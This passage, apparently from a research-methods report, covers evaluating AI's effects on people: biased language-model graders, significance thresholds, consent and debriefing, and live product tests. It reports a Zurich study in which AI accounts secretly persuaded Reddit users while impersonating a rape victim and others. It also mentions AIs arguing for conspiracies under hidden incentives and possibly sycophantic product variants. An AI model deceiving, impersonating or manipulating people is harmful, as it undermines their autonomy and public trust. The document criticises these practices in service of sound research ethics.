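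Short studies can also miss effects that take time to develop, such as the attachment to AI seen in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. But Paskov and colleagues point out that in longer, more natural studies, participants have more opportunity to cheat or share tips, and the model has more time to change.

### Language models as graders

Many of these experiments use a language model to score essays or transcripts. Random scoring errors mainly add noise, but errors that are more common in one group create a false effect. Suppose half the answers in each group are correct, but the grader tends to mark wrong answers as correct when they are fluently written. It passes 5% of the wrong answers from people without AI and 15% of those from people whose writing an AI has polished. The groups appear to score 52.5% and 57.5%, a false difference of 5 points. The grader would still agree with a perfect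 human grader on 95% of all answers, so high overall agreement does not show that the comparison is fair.

The researcher can compare the model's scores with those of blinded human graders on a random sample, as in a manipulation check, but should estimate the model's errors separately for each group and correct for them. With 200 answers from each group, the estimate of the 5-point bias would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a small check may not be enough.

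### What a stricter threshold costs

Kelly and colleagues set out 33 guidelines for avoiding such problems, based on five principles:

- Construct validity: the outcome measures what the researcher says it measures.
- Internal validity: the AI caused the difference between the groups.
- External validity: the results apply to the people, tasks and settings that the researcher claims.
- Statistical conclusion validity: the statistical evidence is strong enough for the claim.
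- Transparency, repeatability and verification: other people can check the work.

Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are better.

The p < 0.005 threshold for new causal claims raises the required sample by about 70%. Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with 80% power takes 296 people per group at this threshold, compared with 175 at p < 0.05. A study that kept to 175 per group would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect at the stricter threshold. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

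The stricter threshold greatly reduces false positives. Suppose researchers test 100 design features with 80% power, and 10 of them really affect users. At a threshold of 0.05, they would find 8 real effects and 4 or 5 false ones. At 0.005, they would probably find 8 real effects and no false ones, but would need 70% more participants to keep the same power.

Repeating only the significant experiments would take fewer participants. If researchers used the 0.05 threshold both times, they would confirm 6 or 7 real effects and almost no false ones, with about 13% more participants in total. This seems the better approach for screening many features, although it misses more real effects. The stricter threshold makes more sense when a decision depends on a single study that nobody is likely to repeat. Neither approach protects against bias, because in a large enough study the grader's false 5-point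 effect would be significant at 0.005 and again in a replication.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

Testing whether an AI can mislead people may require letting it mislead some of them. A team from the University of Zurich ran a persuasion experiment on people who didn't know they were taking part. Over four months, the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views, according to The Decoder.

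The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers also used an AI to infer users' age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told that AI that the users had consented.

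The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university formally warned the principal investigator. It at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal, but the researchers later apologised and decided not to publish.

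The argument that researchers must conceal the experiment itself is weak, because they can conceal an AI's identity or aims without doing so. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had agreed to take part, although they did not know whether their partner was human. In the eight-week field experiment, participants knew from the start that they might see persuasive information, and an automatic system alerted the researchers to unsafe exchanges. One drawback of these designs is that people who have agreed to join a study may behave differently from ordinary forum users.

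Individual consent may also not be enough in a public forum, where secret AI accounts can damage everyone's trust. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the Zurich comments, suggests that future guidelines may need to include community consultation, disclosure of AI authorship and a ban on impersonation.

Other researchers have used more safeguards when misleading participants. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people knew they were talking to an AI and that its information might be inaccurate. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) states that everyone assigned to an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory completed a corrective debriefing before leaving. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the consent form said it did not describe every detail of the study, and participants later learned about the AI's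 hidden incentive.

Telling participants everything at the start respects them most, but it can change the result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, halved a chatbot's influence by revealing its goal and instructions. A reasonable compromise is to warn people about the kind of risk involved, such as false or persuasive information, and explain the details afterwards. Researchers should then correct specific false claims, check that the correction worked and let people withdraw their data. They should also send the correction to anyone who leaves early, since those people may otherwise keep believing what the AI told them. If more people withdraw their data from one group than the other, researchers have to treat this like any other uneven dropout.

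### What live product tests add

In a live product test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of the product. These tests largely avoid artificial tasks and unrepresentative samples, because people are using the product for their own goals, often for months. The samples can also be large enough to detect very small effects. With 100,000 users in each group, a company has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.013 standard deviations.

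Companies often release new features in stages anyway. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues sees this as a cheap and underused opportunity for research. Comparing users who have the feature with those who don't yet have it is fair if the order of release has nothing to do with who the users are, for example if it is random. If paying subscribers get the feature first, the company will be comparing subscribers with everyone else.

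The main weakness is the choice of outcomes. Product records show how many messages people send, whether they come back and how they rate the answers, but usually not whether their beliefs are accurate, whether their confidence is justified, how well they reason without the AI or whether they stand by their decisions. Suppose the "not sure" label lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points but also makes 2% of users stop using the assistant. The company would see only the lost users in its records and might remove a label that was preventing mistakes.

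A company can fill this gap by inviting a random sample from each group to answer some factual questions with the assistant and different ones without it a few weeks later. The company can sometimes measure real decisions too, as Holz and colleagues did with property tax appeals.

Live tests raise the same ethical problem as the Zurich experiment if a company makes its AI more sycophantic or manipulative for users who have not agreed to this. Restricting such tests to volunteers would solve much of the problem but would make the sample less representative.
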